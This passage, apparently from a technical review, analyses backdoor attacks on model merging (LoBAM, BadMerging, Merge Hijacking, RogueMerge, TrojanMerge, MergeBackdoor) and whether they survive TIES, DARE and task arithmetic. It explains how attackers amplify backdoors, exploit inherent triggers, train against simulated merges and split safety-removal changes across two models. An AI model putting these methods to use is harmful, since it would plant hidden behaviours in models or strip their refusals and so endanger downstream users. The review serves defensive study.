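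Without the dropping step, the ASR under task arithmetic was only about 33%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the step removes noise from the backdoor vector, which is possible. But dropping and rescaling preserve the vector's expected effect, so by the linear argument the step should change little in a merge that has no filter. The benefit may come from nonlinear effects or from the fine-tuning that follows. The paper has no control that drops entries regardless of size, which would show whether the ranking matters.

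On the attacker's own task, the attack success rate was 0% without amplification and rose to 100% as the amplification factor increased. Oddly, the rate on the other two tasks was 100% at every factor tested, even without amplification.

The attack also worked less well in merges with models that Yuan and colleagues had not trained. When they merged a malicious model with two public mathematics models, the ASR was 81% on the sentence-comparison task and 77% on school mathematics problems.

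### Keeping entries that agree across several comparisons

To reduce the noise from ordinary differences between training runs, Pawlak and colleagues subtract each of several clean models from the same backdoored model. They add up the resulting backdoor vectors but set an entry to zero unless it has the same sign in all of them.

Suppose the backdoored model raised a weight by 0.5, while three clean models raised it by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the attacker keeps the entry and gives it their sum, 0.9. If the backdoored model had raised the weight by only 0.15, the differences would be 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, and the attacker would discard the entry. An entry survives only if the backdoored model's weight is higher than in every clean model or lower than in every clean model.

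When the backdoored model is compared with five clean ones, it has the highest or lowest value by chance for a third of the weights that the backdoor didn't affect, so the mask is a fairly coarse filter. It raised the Hoyer sparsity of the backdoor vector from 0.33 to about 0.55, but at least a fifth of the entries in a vector with that sparsity must be nonzero.

This procedure also amplifies the backdoor. The sum of five backdoor vectors is five times the difference between the backdoored model and the average clean one, and the mask doesn't rescale the entries it keeps. Those entries should therefore be large enough to survive trimming, and there should be enough of them for the backdoor to survive DARE's random dropping.

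The backdoor is less certain to pass the sign vote, because the attacker keeps entries where the backdoored model's differences from clean models agree in sign. If three clean models lower a weight by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the backdoored model lowers it by only 0.1, all the differences are positive. The attacker keeps the entry as positive, but the entries of benign models for the same task would be negative. The merge then elects the backdoor's sign only if the amplified entry is larger in magnitude than all of theirs combined.

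The main test again merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, using task arithmetic. The attack success rate (ASR) of the *BadMerging* attack on CIFAR100 rose from 27% to 97%. Averaging the backdoor vectors without a mask or amplification gave 28%, and a random mask that kept the same number of summed entries gave 36%.

The random mask shows that it matters which entries the attacker keeps, but the reason could be their size. Entries whose signs agree tend to have larger sums, so a mask that selects them tends to keep more weight change than a random mask with the same number of entries. If a random mask keeps a third of the entries at five times their usual size, the expected effect is only about 1.7 times that of one backdoor vector, which fits the small rise from 27% to 36%. The comparison also lacks the simplest alternative, a fivefold amplification with no mask, which would show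 whether the mask does anything that LoBAM's method can't.

Results for BadNets suggest that much of the attack's success came from amplification. With a merging coefficient of 0.1, the sum of five vectors enters the merge at about half the size of one undiluted backdoor vector, and the ASR was 12% on CIFAR100 and 29% on ImageNet100. In merges of six models with a coefficient of 0.2, the sum enters at about full size, and the ASR was 100% on both datasets. Without the procedure, the ASR of BadNets stayed below 0.5% in all four cases. The smaller merges also contained fewer clean models that could counteract the backdoor, but the arithmetic of dilution would predict a jump this large.

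An appendix repeats the ten-model test with TIES.

| Attack and dataset | Task arithmetic, original | Task arithmetic, sparse vector | TIES, original | TIES, sparse vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadMerging*, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 97.2% | 58.2% | 99.9% |
| *BadMerging*, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 100.0% | 67.4% | 100.0% |
| BadNets, CIFAR100 | 0.2% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 18.1% |
| BadNets, ImageNet100 | 0.3% | 29.5% | 0.3% | 20.0% |

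TIES neither stopped the strengthened attacks nor consistently helped them. The BadNets results varied widely, with standard deviations of 9 to 12 percentage points, so the differences between TIES and task arithmetic may be due to chance. Pawlak and colleagues did not test DARE. With task arithmetic on a larger image model, ViT-L/14, strengthening the attack from *BadMerging* raised its success rate from below 0.3% on both datasets to 32% on CIFAR100 and 94% on ImageNet100.

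### A re-test on longer tasks

The most informative check on these claims comes from *RogueMerge*, a competing attack in which Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoor against simulated merges. They used LoBAM and Merge Hijacking as baselines and merged four Llama-3-8B models, one each fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. Before merging, both baseline backdoors worked on every triggered prompt. The table shows how often they still worked afterwards. The in-domain prompts come from instruction following, the attacker's advertised task, and the rest come from the other three tasks. AIM is a merging method that adjusts weights according to the network's internal activations.

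| Merging method | LoBAM, in-domain | LoBAM, other tasks | Merge Hijacking, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 13% | 38.7% | 0% |
| TIES | 26% | 69.7% | 0% |
| DELLA | 45% | 73.7% | 0% |
| AIM | 6% | 25.3% | 0% |

Merge Hijacking failed even under task arithmetic, which doesn't filter weights, so filtering can't explain the failure. Greater dilution doesn't seem to explain it either, because the default merging coefficient in the re-test was 0.3, close to the one-third share in the original tests. The re-test merged four models instead of three, but that doesn't seem to be the cause, because Yuan and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% in merges of up to six.

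The amount of training is a more plausible cause. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 500 examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 20,000. Merge Hijacking fine-tunes on the advertised task after amplification. This fine-tuning only has to keep the trigger working in the unmerged model, so longer training could reduce the extra strength that the backdoor needs to survive dilution. LoBAM amplifies last, so no later training can undo the amplification. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

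The tasks and the attack data also differed. The re-test used varied prompts that call for longer answers, and the backdoor had to produce an exact web address. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model writes one token at a time, small errors from merging build up and break the attack. This can't be the full explanation, because LoBAM still worked on up to 74% of prompts, and Yuan and colleagues had reported success rates of 97% on mathematics and 93% on programming in a merge of two models. Zhang and colleagues also built the backdoor vector from a single dataset instead of a mixture of four, but in the original tests, using one dataset reduced the ASR only to about 87%.

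Zhang and colleagues also adapted LoBAM. They computed the backdoor vector on a task other than the advertised one, such as mathematics, and added it to an instruction-following model. This may be why LoBAM worked better on the other tasks than on the in-domain prompts. They had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, but they report that tuning the baselines for each attack goal improved them only slightly.

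### Why did TIES and DELLA help LoBAM?

LoBAM's in-domain attack success rate doubled under TIES and more than tripled under DELLA. With 100 in-domain prompts and 300 others, random variation between prompts is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Less dilution is an obvious possible explanation, because TIES and DELLA both normally end with a disjoint mean. However, Zhang and colleagues used the default settings and don't list the coefficients or densities, so the size of this effect is unknown.

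Their utility scores indirectly test whether TIES simply gave the attacker's model a larger coefficient, which should also have strengthened the model's advertised skill. In merges without an attack, the instruction-following score was 29.7 under both task arithmetic and TIES, compared with 20.3 for the base model and 45.9 for the specialist, so both merges kept about 37% of the specialist's gain. Under DELLA the score was 33.0, about half of the gain. A larger effective coefficient could explain part of the rise under DELLA, but it doesn't fit the TIES result well.

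Trimming combined with the disjoint mean explains this better. Trimming removes many small entries that contribute to a skill, and the disjoint mean compensates by restoring some of the larger ones. An amplified backdoor has more of its effect in large entries, so it loses less to trimming and gains just as much from the mean. This explanation is plausible but not established, because benchmark scores don't rise in proportion to the coefficient.

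The original tests of *Merge Hijacking* also included LoBAM as a baseline, and in those tests DELLA gave LoBAM no advantage over task arithmetic. On the attacker's task, a moderately amplified LoBAM had an ASR of 76% under task arithmetic and 73% under DELLA on Qwen-7B, and 88% and 84% on Mistral-7B. Yuan and colleagues describe their DELLA as ranking, dropping and rescaling, and don't mention a sign vote or disjoint mean. If their merges ended with a scaled sum, we would expect nearly equal results from the two methods. The contrast with the re-test suggests that LoBAM was helped there by the averaging step rather than by the way DELLA drops entries. Confirming this would require running both versions of DELLA on the same models with the same coefficient.

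### What amplification costs

Amplifying a backdoor can damage the model enough to expose the attack. In the re-test by Zhang and colleagues, a clean instruction-following model scored 226% of the base model's result on the advertised task. The LoBAM model scored 71%, worse than the base model it was supposed to improve. The Merge Hijacking model scored 162%, better than the base model but well below the clean one.

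Yuan and colleagues found even greater damage from LoBAM on Llama-3-8B. A clean model solved about 81% of the sentence-comparison problems, while the LoBAM model solved 6% with moderate amplification and none with stronger amplification. Each problem has only two valid answers, so these scores mean the model mostly gave neither.

When three models were merged at equal shares, moderate amplification left the backdoor at about two thirds of its original strength, and the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1%. Stronger amplification raised the backdoor slightly above its original strength, and the ASR reached 100%. The trade-off between ASR and the released model's accuracy was milder on Qwen-7B, where moderate amplification gave an ASR of about 76% and the released model still solved 69% of the problems, while a clean model solved roughly 87%.

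Fine-tuning after amplification can repair much of the damage. In Merge Hijacking, this last step raised the merged Llama model's scores on the three tasks from 70–78% to 74–85%, and the ASR was 100% with or without it. But if longer fine-tuning also reduces the amplification, as the re-test may indicate, the attacker has to accept a weaker backdoor to make the released model look good.

Sparse Backdoor Vectors harmed the merged model much less in the image tests. Merged accuracy fell by no more than about 1.4 percentage points, even where the ASR reached 100%. This could be because image classification tolerates weight changes better than text generation does, or because the mask removes changes that would do harm without helping the backdoor.

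Running the advertised benchmark on each downloaded model would have exposed the LoBAM language models immediately. Testing only the merged model is less reliable, because merging can hide the damage. In one merge with Model Breadcrumbs, strongly amplified LoBAM had an ASR of 100%, yet the merged model scored 84.4% on the question-answering task, against 84.2% without the attack. The only obvious damage was on the attacker's own task, where the score fell from 76% to 50%.

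## Can a backdoor survive without being concentrated in large weights?

A backdoor can survive without being concentrated in large weights. BadMerging survives TIES because its trigger exploits a weakness that the base model already has, and TIES and DARE never alter the base model. RogueMerge survives both TIES and DARE because the attacker trains the malicious model on simulated merges until the backdoor still works after them. Neither attack is designed to move the backdoor into large weights, though RogueMerge's training might do so as a side effect.

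### A trigger that the base model already falls for

A small patch of pixels can often push an image classifier towards a particular wrong answer, even if nobody has tampered with its weights. An attacker finds such a patch by adjusting its pixels until the score of the target class rises on many images at once. This requires access to the model's weights, and everyone who fine-tunes a model for merging has the weights of the base model. Pawlak and colleagues call such patches inherent triggers, and use "injected" for triggers with a fixed pattern that a model has to learn during training, as in BadNets.

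Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging for an attacker who can't control λ, the coefficient on the attacker's task vector. At λ = 0 the attacker's model contributes nothing, so the trigger has to fool a merge of benign models. At λ = 1 the attacker's weights largely determine how the merged model handles a triggered image. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the image's internal representation moves gradually between its positions at those two values, so a trigger that works at both has a good chance of working in between.

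The attacker doesn't have the benign models, so they optimise the patch on the base model. The base model is a good substitute when the benign models serve other tasks, because their task vectors are nearly at right angles to the attacker's. Giving the attacker the real benign task vectors raised the attack success rate (ASR) only from 98.1% to 100%. The attacker then fine-tunes a model on the advertised task and trains it to respond to the same patch.

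Succeeding at both ends doesn't guarantee success in between. The region of representations that the classifier assigns to the target class can have a curved boundary, so a triggered image may be inside it at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but outside it at λ = 0.3. The training loss therefore uses a mixture of two representations of the same triggered image:

z = p · z(attacker's model) + (1 − p) · z(base model)

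The loss is high when the classifier assigns z to any class other than the target, and p takes a new random value at every step. Mixing representations only approximates mixing weights, and this training includes no trimming or sign election. The interpolation matters most for large models. On ViT-L/14, the largest image model tested, the interpolation loss gave an ASR of 94.5% under task arithmetic and almost 100% under TIES, while an ordinary loss gave a much lower ASR.

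### TIES weakens one half of the attack and strengthens the other

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two halves of BadMerging separately, in the six-model merges where the ordinary backdoors failed. With the optimised trigger alone, the attacker contributes a model with no planted backdoor. With the interpolation loss alone, the attacker plants a backdoor but doesn't first optimise the trigger on the base model. The table shows the ASR after merging, with the attacker's task in the column headings.

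| Attack | Task arithmetic, CIFAR100 | TIES, CIFAR100 | Task arithmetic, ImageNet100 | TIES, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger alone | 18.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| Interpolation loss alone | 21.8% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Both | 98.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

TIES weakens the planted backdoor, as it does ordinary backdoors, but the trigger alone works better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the TIES merge staying closer to the base model, for which the attacker optimised the trigger. The RegMean results support this explanation, because RegMean also stays close to the base model but doesn't filter anything, and the trigger alone reached 42% and 51% on the two datasets.

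When Zhang and colleagues left the attacker's CIFAR100 model out of the merge, the trigger still worked on 96% of images under task arithmetic and 98% under TIES, even though the five remaining models had no planted backdoor. Adding a clean CIFAR100 model lowered these rates to 18% and 52%. On that clean model alone, the trigger worked only 0.5% of the time. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR100 removes most of the weakness to the trigger, and that merging preserves part of this effect. TIES preserves less of it, probably because trimming discards many of the weight changes that produce it.

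Replacing the clean CIFAR100 model with the backdoored one restores an ASR of 98% or 99%. The base model already responds to the trigger, so the backdoored weights mainly have to prevent fine-tuning from removing that response. A diluted and trimmed task vector can do this much more easily than it can create a strong response from nothing, and it doesn't require unusually large entries. In the sparsity measurements, BadMerging's backdoor vectors were about as spread out as ordinary task vectors.

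Zhang and colleagues didn't test DARE. It preserves each weight change on average, so it shouldn't move the merged model systematically closer to the base model the way TIES does. At drop rates low enough for the model to keep working, DARE would probably give results close to those of task arithmetic.

BadMerging also works when the trigger is a faint disturbance spread over the image instead of a visible patch. Its attack success rate was then 94.5% under task arithmetic and 98.5% under TIES, compared with 13.5% and 20.3% for the best competing attack with an invisible trigger.

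### The trigger can work when every model is clean

Pawlak and colleagues merged growing numbers of clean models and tested both kinds of trigger on the merged models. Injected triggers had no effect because no model had learned them, but inherent triggers kept working. Adding more models for an inherent trigger's own task weakened the trigger, which fits the repair seen with CIFAR100. Adding models for other tasks did not weaken it.

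Such a merge has no backdoor vector to filter, so filtering can only change how much of the benign models' repair is kept. Discarding more of every task vector would eventually leave only the base model, where the trigger works best. Heavy trimming, which weakens an ordinary backdoor, can therefore make this kind of trigger more effective.

How much an inherent trigger helps depends on the base model. When Pawlak and colleagues repeated their ten-model merges with ConvNeXt, an image model with a different architecture, BadMerging's ASR under task arithmetic fell from 27% to 11% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to 4% on ImageNet100. With ViT-L/14 it was close to zero. They suspect that ViT-L/14 is harder to attack because it divides images into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which are too small to contain the 22 by 22 trigger.

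Zhang and colleagues reported higher ASRs, all above 90%, for merges of models for the same task. For these merges, their algorithm optimises the trigger on a clean model that the attacker has already fine-tuned for the task. The trigger then exploits a weakness that remains after fine-tuning, and other models for the task may share it. Pawlak and colleagues say they optimised their triggers on the base model, and this difference may explain part of the gap. The target classes for CIFAR100 also differed. Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five mammals that live in or near water, while Zhang and colleagues mainly used a fish.

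### Attacking a task that another model supplies

BadMerging can also target a class that belongs to a benign provider's task. In the main example, the attacker supplies a CIFAR100 model and wants the merged model to label any car image containing the trigger as an Acura RL, although someone else supplies the model that recognises cars. The attacker knows the name of the class and has a few pictures of it, but doesn't know which other cars the task includes.

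This is possible because CLIP matches images to class names, and everyone leaves the text part of the model unchanged. The attacker adds a few hundred unrelated class names and optimises the trigger until images are closer to the target class, "Acura RL", than to any of them. The model already classifies the few available pictures as the target class, so they are less useful for optimising the trigger. The attacker therefore crops them and alters them imperceptibly so that the model misclassifies them, then searches for a trigger patch that makes the model classify them as the target class again.

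The ASR was 96.3% under task arithmetic and 90.3% under TIES. Without the attacker's model in the merge, the trigger worked on 61% and 64% of images respectively, so the planted weights raised the ASR above what the trigger achieved alone. This may be why TIES slightly reduced the ASR here but raised it in the CIFAR100 test. For four other target classes from different tasks, the ASR under TIES ranged from 96.9% to 99.6%.

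One model can carry many such backdoors. Zhang and colleagues planted 15 in the same model, with some targets in its own task and some in other tasks. The average ASR was still 96.5%, and accuracy on clean images barely changed.

### Training against simulated merges

BadMerging depends on an image model's existing weakness. *RogueMerge*, which has the same first author, targets language models and doesn't need the trigger to affect the base model. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks fail because the attacker prepares the backdoor without considering the merge. RogueMerge instead simulates a merge at every training step:

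θ(simulated) = θ(base) + cτ + ε

Here τ is the malicious task vector, c is a merging coefficient drawn at random from a commonly used range, and ε is a disturbance that stands for the unknown benign models. The attacker doesn't collect or train any benign models to estimate ε. Each training step searches for the disturbance of fixed length δ that harms the backdoor most, then adjusts τ so that the backdoor works despite it.

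The worst disturbance is easy to approximate. Let L be the attack loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and let g be its gradient, meaning how fast the loss rises as each weight changes. The most harmful small step goes in the direction of g, and to first order

L(after the disturbance) ≈ L(before) + δ‖g‖

Reducing the left side requires a low loss and a small gradient, so the training favours a flat region of weight space, where moderate changes in any direction leave the backdoor working. The same simulated merges also include clean prompts so that the model stays useful after merging. A separate loss trains the unmerged model on its advertised task, and another term makes the attack less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

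The main test used the same four-model merges in which LoBAM and Merge Hijacking did poorly. The backdoor makes the model write a particular web address when the prompt contains a made-up word.

| Merging method | ASR, attacker's own task | ASR, other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 100% | 99% |
| TIES | 100% | 99.3% |
| DELLA | 100% | 100% |
| AIM | 100% | 99% |
| DARE | 100% | 96.3% |
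| Model Breadcrumbs | 100% | 98.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the attack also produced a backdoor that worked every time before merging, but its ASR was zero after merging with task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA or AIM. Since both backdoors worked perfectly before merging, the difference between RogueMerge and ordinary fine-tuning comes from how the attacker trains the model.

RogueMerge also avoids the damage that made amplified language models easy to spot. Its backdoored model reached 232% of the base model's score on the advertised task, slightly more than the clean specialist did.

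With task arithmetic, the attack also worked on other base models, though not always as well. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the ASR was 73% on the attacker's own task and 89% on the others. Across all prompts, it was 79% on Qwen3 and 100% on Granite 3.3. When the attacker used the original Llama 3 but the benign models came from a version further trained on astronomy texts, the ASR fell from 99% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues didn't report TIES or DARE results for these variations.

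### Why does it carry over to filtered merges?

The simulation uses only plain weighted addition, but the same formula can describe a filtered merge if we count everything the filter changes as part of ε or c.

Trimming mostly acts like a smaller coefficient c, because it removes part of the malicious task vector. If trimming keeps 30% of the backdoor's effect and the disjoint mean leaves the surviving entries at full size, the backdoor is about as strong as in plain addition with a coefficient of 0.3, which is a typical value. A backdoor trained to work at such coefficients can therefore still work after trimming removes much of its effect.

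The errors from DARE are closer to random noise, and in d dimensions a disturbance in a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along g. The adapters that Zhang and colleagues trained have about 60 million parameters, so random noise would need to be nearly 8,000 times as long as the worst-case disturbance to do the same first-order harm. This rough comparison ignores nonlinear effects and that DARE's errors are larger where the weight changes are larger. But it suggests why a model trained against worst-case disturbances could easily tolerate random dropping.

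The backdoor survived TIES as Zhang and colleagues ran it, but we can't tell how much trimming it withstood because they don't specify the density or how entries were ranked. All models in the test changed only the attention matrices, which contain about 17% of Llama-3-8B's weights. If the software kept the largest 20% of entries across the whole model, trimming would have removed only zeros. If it kept the largest 20% within each matrix, trimming would have removed four fifths of the changes in every attention matrix. The same limitation applies to their re-tests of LoBAM and Merge Hijacking.

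### Which part of the training matters?

Zhang and colleagues published no test of the backdoor attack with only the simulated merging removed. They published such tests for two other attacks, one of which makes the merged model more willing to answer harmful requests without any trigger. For that attack, on requests similar to the training data, ordinary fine-tuning had an ASR of 4% under task arithmetic. Adding simulated merging raised it to 42%, and adding the term for small prompt changes raised it to 76%. Under TIES, the corresponding numbers were 3%, 57% and 92%. These tests turn on the random coefficients and the disturbance together, so they can't show how much each contributes.

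Other tests varied the disturbance. Backdoors required a larger δ than the attack on harmful requests, and beyond a certain level, increasing δ further made little difference. In an attack that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions, replacing the worst-case disturbance with random noise lowered the ASR from 78% to below 30%. The dimension argument explains this too, since random noise rarely points in a direction that harms the attack and so gives the training little to correct.

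Replacing the simulated merges with existing methods for making models robust to weight changes also lowered the ASR of the attack on harmful requests, by 38% with one method and 30% with the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods protect the model as released, whereas RogueMerge protects it after merging has scaled down its task vector.

In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also train one malicious model against worst-case weight changes that represent an unknown merge. Their backdoor is inactive in the released model, even when the trigger is present, and becomes active only after merging. They prove that such a model must lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so that the weight change from merging can push it across.

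### Does the training concentrate the backdoor anyway?

Nobody appears to have measured whether RogueMerge's backdoor is concentrated in large weights. Zhang and colleagues say the attack relies on "functional directions" rather than the size of individual weight changes, but they don't report a sparsity index or the share of the backdoor in the largest entries. When explaining why backdoors require a larger δ, they write that backdoors depend on "precise, sparse parameter activations", which sounds more like concentration.

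The worst-case disturbance gives no obvious reason to concentrate the backdoor, because its limit applies to the total length of the weight change, whether that length comes from a few large entries or many small ones. The random coefficients could matter more, because the backdoor may have to become stronger relative to the advertised skill to work at a low coefficient. Training would then amplify the backdoor by itself, which would move the backdoor's entries up the magnitude ranking even if they remained spread out.

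The published results don't settle this. In a defence test, limiting the length of each task vector could eliminate the backdoor, which suggests that the backdoor needs a certain overall size. But this limit shrinks all of a vector's entries by the same factor, so the result doesn't show how the backdoor is distributed among them.

The attack on harmful requests did worse under DELLA than under the other methods, with an ASR of 54% on familiar requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DELLA dropping small entries more often, which would mean that some of the important entries are small. However, the same attack reached 92% under TIES, which is supposed to discard small entries altogether. The backdoor itself had an ASR of 100% under both methods, so these tests can't show whether a stricter filter would have weakened it.

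Researchers could test this by training a clean model on the same advertised task, subtracting it from the malicious one, and measuring how much of the backdoor's effect remains after trimming the malicious task vector to different densities. Zhang and colleagues plan to share their malicious task vectors with verified academic researchers, so outside groups may be able to run this test without repeating the attack.

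## How much do density, drop rate and the number of models matter?

Stricter filter settings usually weaken an attack, but few researchers have measured how well the merged model still works at those settings. The most detailed sweep covers an attack without a trigger. Most tests that add more models to the merge use task arithmetic rather than TIES or DARE.

### Two models that lose their safety training once merged

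Li and colleagues' attack, TrojanMerge, makes the merged model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. This is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the model does so without any trigger, and both of the merged models come from the attacker.

The attacker starts with two chat models that have learned to refuse harmful requests and computes a weight change ΔW whose subtraction removes much of this safety training. The attacker then splits the change into two parts and subtracts one from each model:

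ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ = 2ΔW

Averaging the two models halves each part, so the merged model ends up with exactly ΔW subtracted. An optimisation procedure searches for parts that are harmless on their own. On harmful requests, each part should change the strength of a layer's activations but not their direction, which should leave refusals intact.

Li and colleagues tested the attack with 520 harmful requests on pairs of models from three families. Merges of the unmodified Llama 2 models answered 2% of the requests, compared with 3% for Llama 3 and 24% for Mistral. After the attack, task arithmetic merges answered 72%, 81% and 85%, respectively.

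The separate models did not look as harmless as the design intends. The two modified Llama 2 models answered 26% and 29% of the requests, up from 3% and 8% before modification. The modified Mistral models scored between 48% and 50% on a general knowledge test, down from 64%. Someone who tested each model before merging could have noticed either problem.

### What each setting did

The table shows how the merge settings affected the share of harmful requests answered. The scaling factor here multiplies the weighted average of the two task vectors, so a factor of 1 gives the full average.

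| Setting | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| TIES density, 10% to 50% | rose from 56% to 88% | 76% to 84% |
| DARE drop rate, up to 0.8 | 80% at best, 14% at 0.8 | above 63% throughout |
| Scaling factor, up to 1 | 20% at low scaling, 81% at 1 | 85% at 1 |

Trimming weakened the attack least. Even when TIES kept 10% of each task vector, the Llama 3 merge answered more than half of the harmful requests. The disjoint mean probably helped, because at 10% density two models rarely both keep an entry for the same weight, so most surviving entries are not halved.

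A low scaling factor was more effective against the attack, which had little effect at 0.4 or below and became much stronger at around 0.6. With two equally weighted models, 0.6 gives each task vector a coefficient of 0.3, a common choice in task arithmetic, so the attack starts to work at about the settings people normally use.

The balance between the two models also mattered. The Mistral merge answered 85% of the requests with a 60:40 weighting, but 47% with 90:10. At 90:10, the merged model contains mostly one part of the attack, and the attacker designed each part to be harmless alone.

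These numbers are close to the best case for the attacker. Where Li and colleagues didn't specify a setting, they tried different combinations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. Someone who chose 10% density and an ordinary scaling factor might therefore get a lower rate of harmful answers than the 56% reported for Llama 3.

### Why did Llama 3 and Mistral react so differently?

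Li and colleagues attribute Mistral's results under DARE to its architecture. A simpler explanation is that the Mistral models had less safety training. Their clean merge already answered 24% of the harmful requests, so a weakened attack may be enough to make it answer many more. Llama 3's clean merge answered 3%, so more of the attack probably had to remain after merging for it to work.

The split between two models could also make this attack unusually sensitive to DARE. Suppose the two parts at some weight are 0.5 and −0.3, which add to 0.2. At a drop rate of 0.8, DARE decides separately for each model whether to drop the entry, and multiplies each surviving entry by five. The sum is then 0 in 64% of cases, 2.5 in 16%, −1.5 in 16% and 1.0 in 4%. The average is still 0.2, but the noise is much larger relative to that average than it would be for a single entry of 0.2. Li and colleagues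 don't report how much the parts cancel each other, so we can't tell whether this affected Llama 3 more than Mistral.

A third possibility is that DARE damaged the Llama 3 merge in general. These task vectors contain all the changes that turned a pre-trained base into a chat model, and DARE works poorly when the changes are large. A model that writes nonsense gives few harmful answers. Low scaling raises the same problem, because it moves the merged model towards a base model that was never trained to follow instructions. The sweeps don't include scores on ordinary tasks, so the drop to 14% could mean that the merged model became safer or just stopped working.

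The exact percentages are a poor guide to ordinary backdoors. An ordinary attacker supplies only one model, and the other models dilute or counteract its changes. But an ordinary backdoor doesn't depend on two parts adding up correctly, so random dropping should disrupt it less. The finding most likely to apply to ordinary backdoors is that a density of 10% can weaken an attack without stopping it.

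### A triggered backdoor split between two models

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker supplies two models, but their attack, MergeBackdoor, uses a trigger. Before merging, each model responds to triggered inputs much like a clean model, with an ASR no better than random guessing. After merging, the ASR can reach nearly 100%.

The attacker trains both models together and merges a copy of them at each step. The separate models learn to answer triggered inputs correctly, while the merged copy learns to give the attacker's answer. The attacker adds up the training signals from both goals and uses them to update the two models. As in RogueMerge, the training includes a simulated merge, but here the attacker knows which two models will be merged.

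Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers, text classifiers and two 7-billion-parameter language models with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For three pairs of image classifiers and three pairs of text classifiers, they also varied the scaling, the weighting of the two models and the share of changes that TIES or DARE resets to zero. They found that the attack success rate stayed high at settings where the merged model still performed normally. The TIES tests cover so many combinations that they advise people with limited hardware to repeat them in coarser steps.

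This result is more useful than a sweep of ASR alone because it connects the attack to the performance a user cares about. Very heavy filtering would presumably still destroy the backdoor, but it would also remove the skills that were the reason for merging. Training both models for their normal tasks and the backdoor at the same time may make the skills and the backdoor depend on similar amounts of weight change, which would explain the result. The result doesn't show that a backdoor in a single model, trained without a simulated merge, would be equally persistent.

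### Adding more models

With n models merged in equal shares, dilution shrinks a backdoor to 1/n of its original size, but it shrinks the benign changes too. If the benign task vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, their combined length in the merge is √(n − 1)/n times that of one vector. Going from three models to six therefore halves the backdoor, but shrinks it by only about 37% relative to the benign changes.

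The results of *Merge Hijacking* fit this calculation. The amplified backdoor worked every time in merges of two to six models. In separate tests with three models, the ASR stayed high when the malicious model had a 20% share but dropped at lower shares. In a merge of six models at equal shares, the malicious one has only 17%. But two benign models with 40% each produce a combined change about one and a half times as long as five with 17% each, so a small share in a three-model merge can weaken a backdoor more than a similar share among many models.

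Zhang and colleagues separated this interference from dilution in their tests of RogueMerge by keeping the malicious model's coefficient fixed while raising the coefficients of the three benign models. The backdoor's ASR fell from 99% with benign coefficients between 0.3 and 0.4 to 85.5% with benign coefficients between 0.4 and 0.5. Stronger benign changes can therefore weaken even a backdoor trained for merging.

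They also varied the malicious model's coefficient between 0.25 and 0.4, and the attack remained effective. They argue that people rarely use a coefficient as low as 0.1 because the model would then contribute too little. But merging ten models equally gives each a coefficient of 0.1, and Pawlak and colleagues used that value in their ten-model tests. The results for 0.25 to 0.4 are therefore not very informative about merges that large.

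Adding models to a merge weakens simple backdoors more than it weakens MergeBackdoor. Besides using their own clean review classifiers, Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model with every possible pair of eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, whose training data they didn't know. The ASR fell significantly across these 28 merges. Wang and colleagues report that MergeBackdoor remained effective when they added clean models to the two malicious ones.

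The sweeps by Zhang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues used task arithmetic. With TIES, the effect of adding models depends on density, because the disjoint mean dilutes a backdoor entry only where another model has kept an entry with the same sign. The table shows the chance that no benign model has kept an entry at a given weight, assuming the models keep entries independently.

| Density | 2 models | 3 models | 6 models | 10 models |
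|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.2% |

At 50% density, a backdoor entry in a six-model merge almost always overlaps with at least one benign entry. At 10% density, more than half of the surviving backdoor entries overlap with none. A strict trim therefore removes more of the backdoor but also reduces much of the protection that additional models provide. Whether a lower density helps overall depends on how highly the backdoor's entries rank within the attacker's model. An amplified backdoor might lose few entries to the trim and benefit more from the reduced overlap with benign entries.

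### Do the tests match the settings people use?

The tested settings only partly overlap with those used in practice. The table compares recommended and published settings with those in attack and fingerprint tests. A dash means the row doesn't include that filter.

| Source | TIES density | DARE drop rate | Models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, recommendation | 20% | – | 7 or 8 in typical tests |
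| Yu and colleagues, published 7-billion merges | – | 0.3 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Recipe in *What is the density for TIES when using DARE* | – | 0.47 | 3 |
| Cong and colleagues, fingerprints | 40% | – | 2 |
| Li and colleagues, TrojanMerge | 10% to 50% | up to 0.8 | 2 |
| *Merge Hijacking* | – | 0.2 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, RogueMerge | software default | software default | 4 |

Shared merge recipes tend to use lower drop rates than DARE's headline 90%. The three-model recipe drops 47%. By the earlier noise formula, dropping 90% produces more than three times as much relative noise as dropping 47%. A backdoor that fails only at very high drop rates would survive merges made with recipes like this one.

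Software defaults are hard to compare with either. The methods overview in Arcee AI's mergekit doesn't recommend a density for TIES or DARE, and users set one in the configuration file. In PaddlePaddle's merging tool, sparsification is off by default, so a user who only sets the merge type to TIES may get the sign vote without any trimming. Testing an attack at default settings is realistic because many users keep them, but it measures the effect of trimming only if the default density is below 100%.

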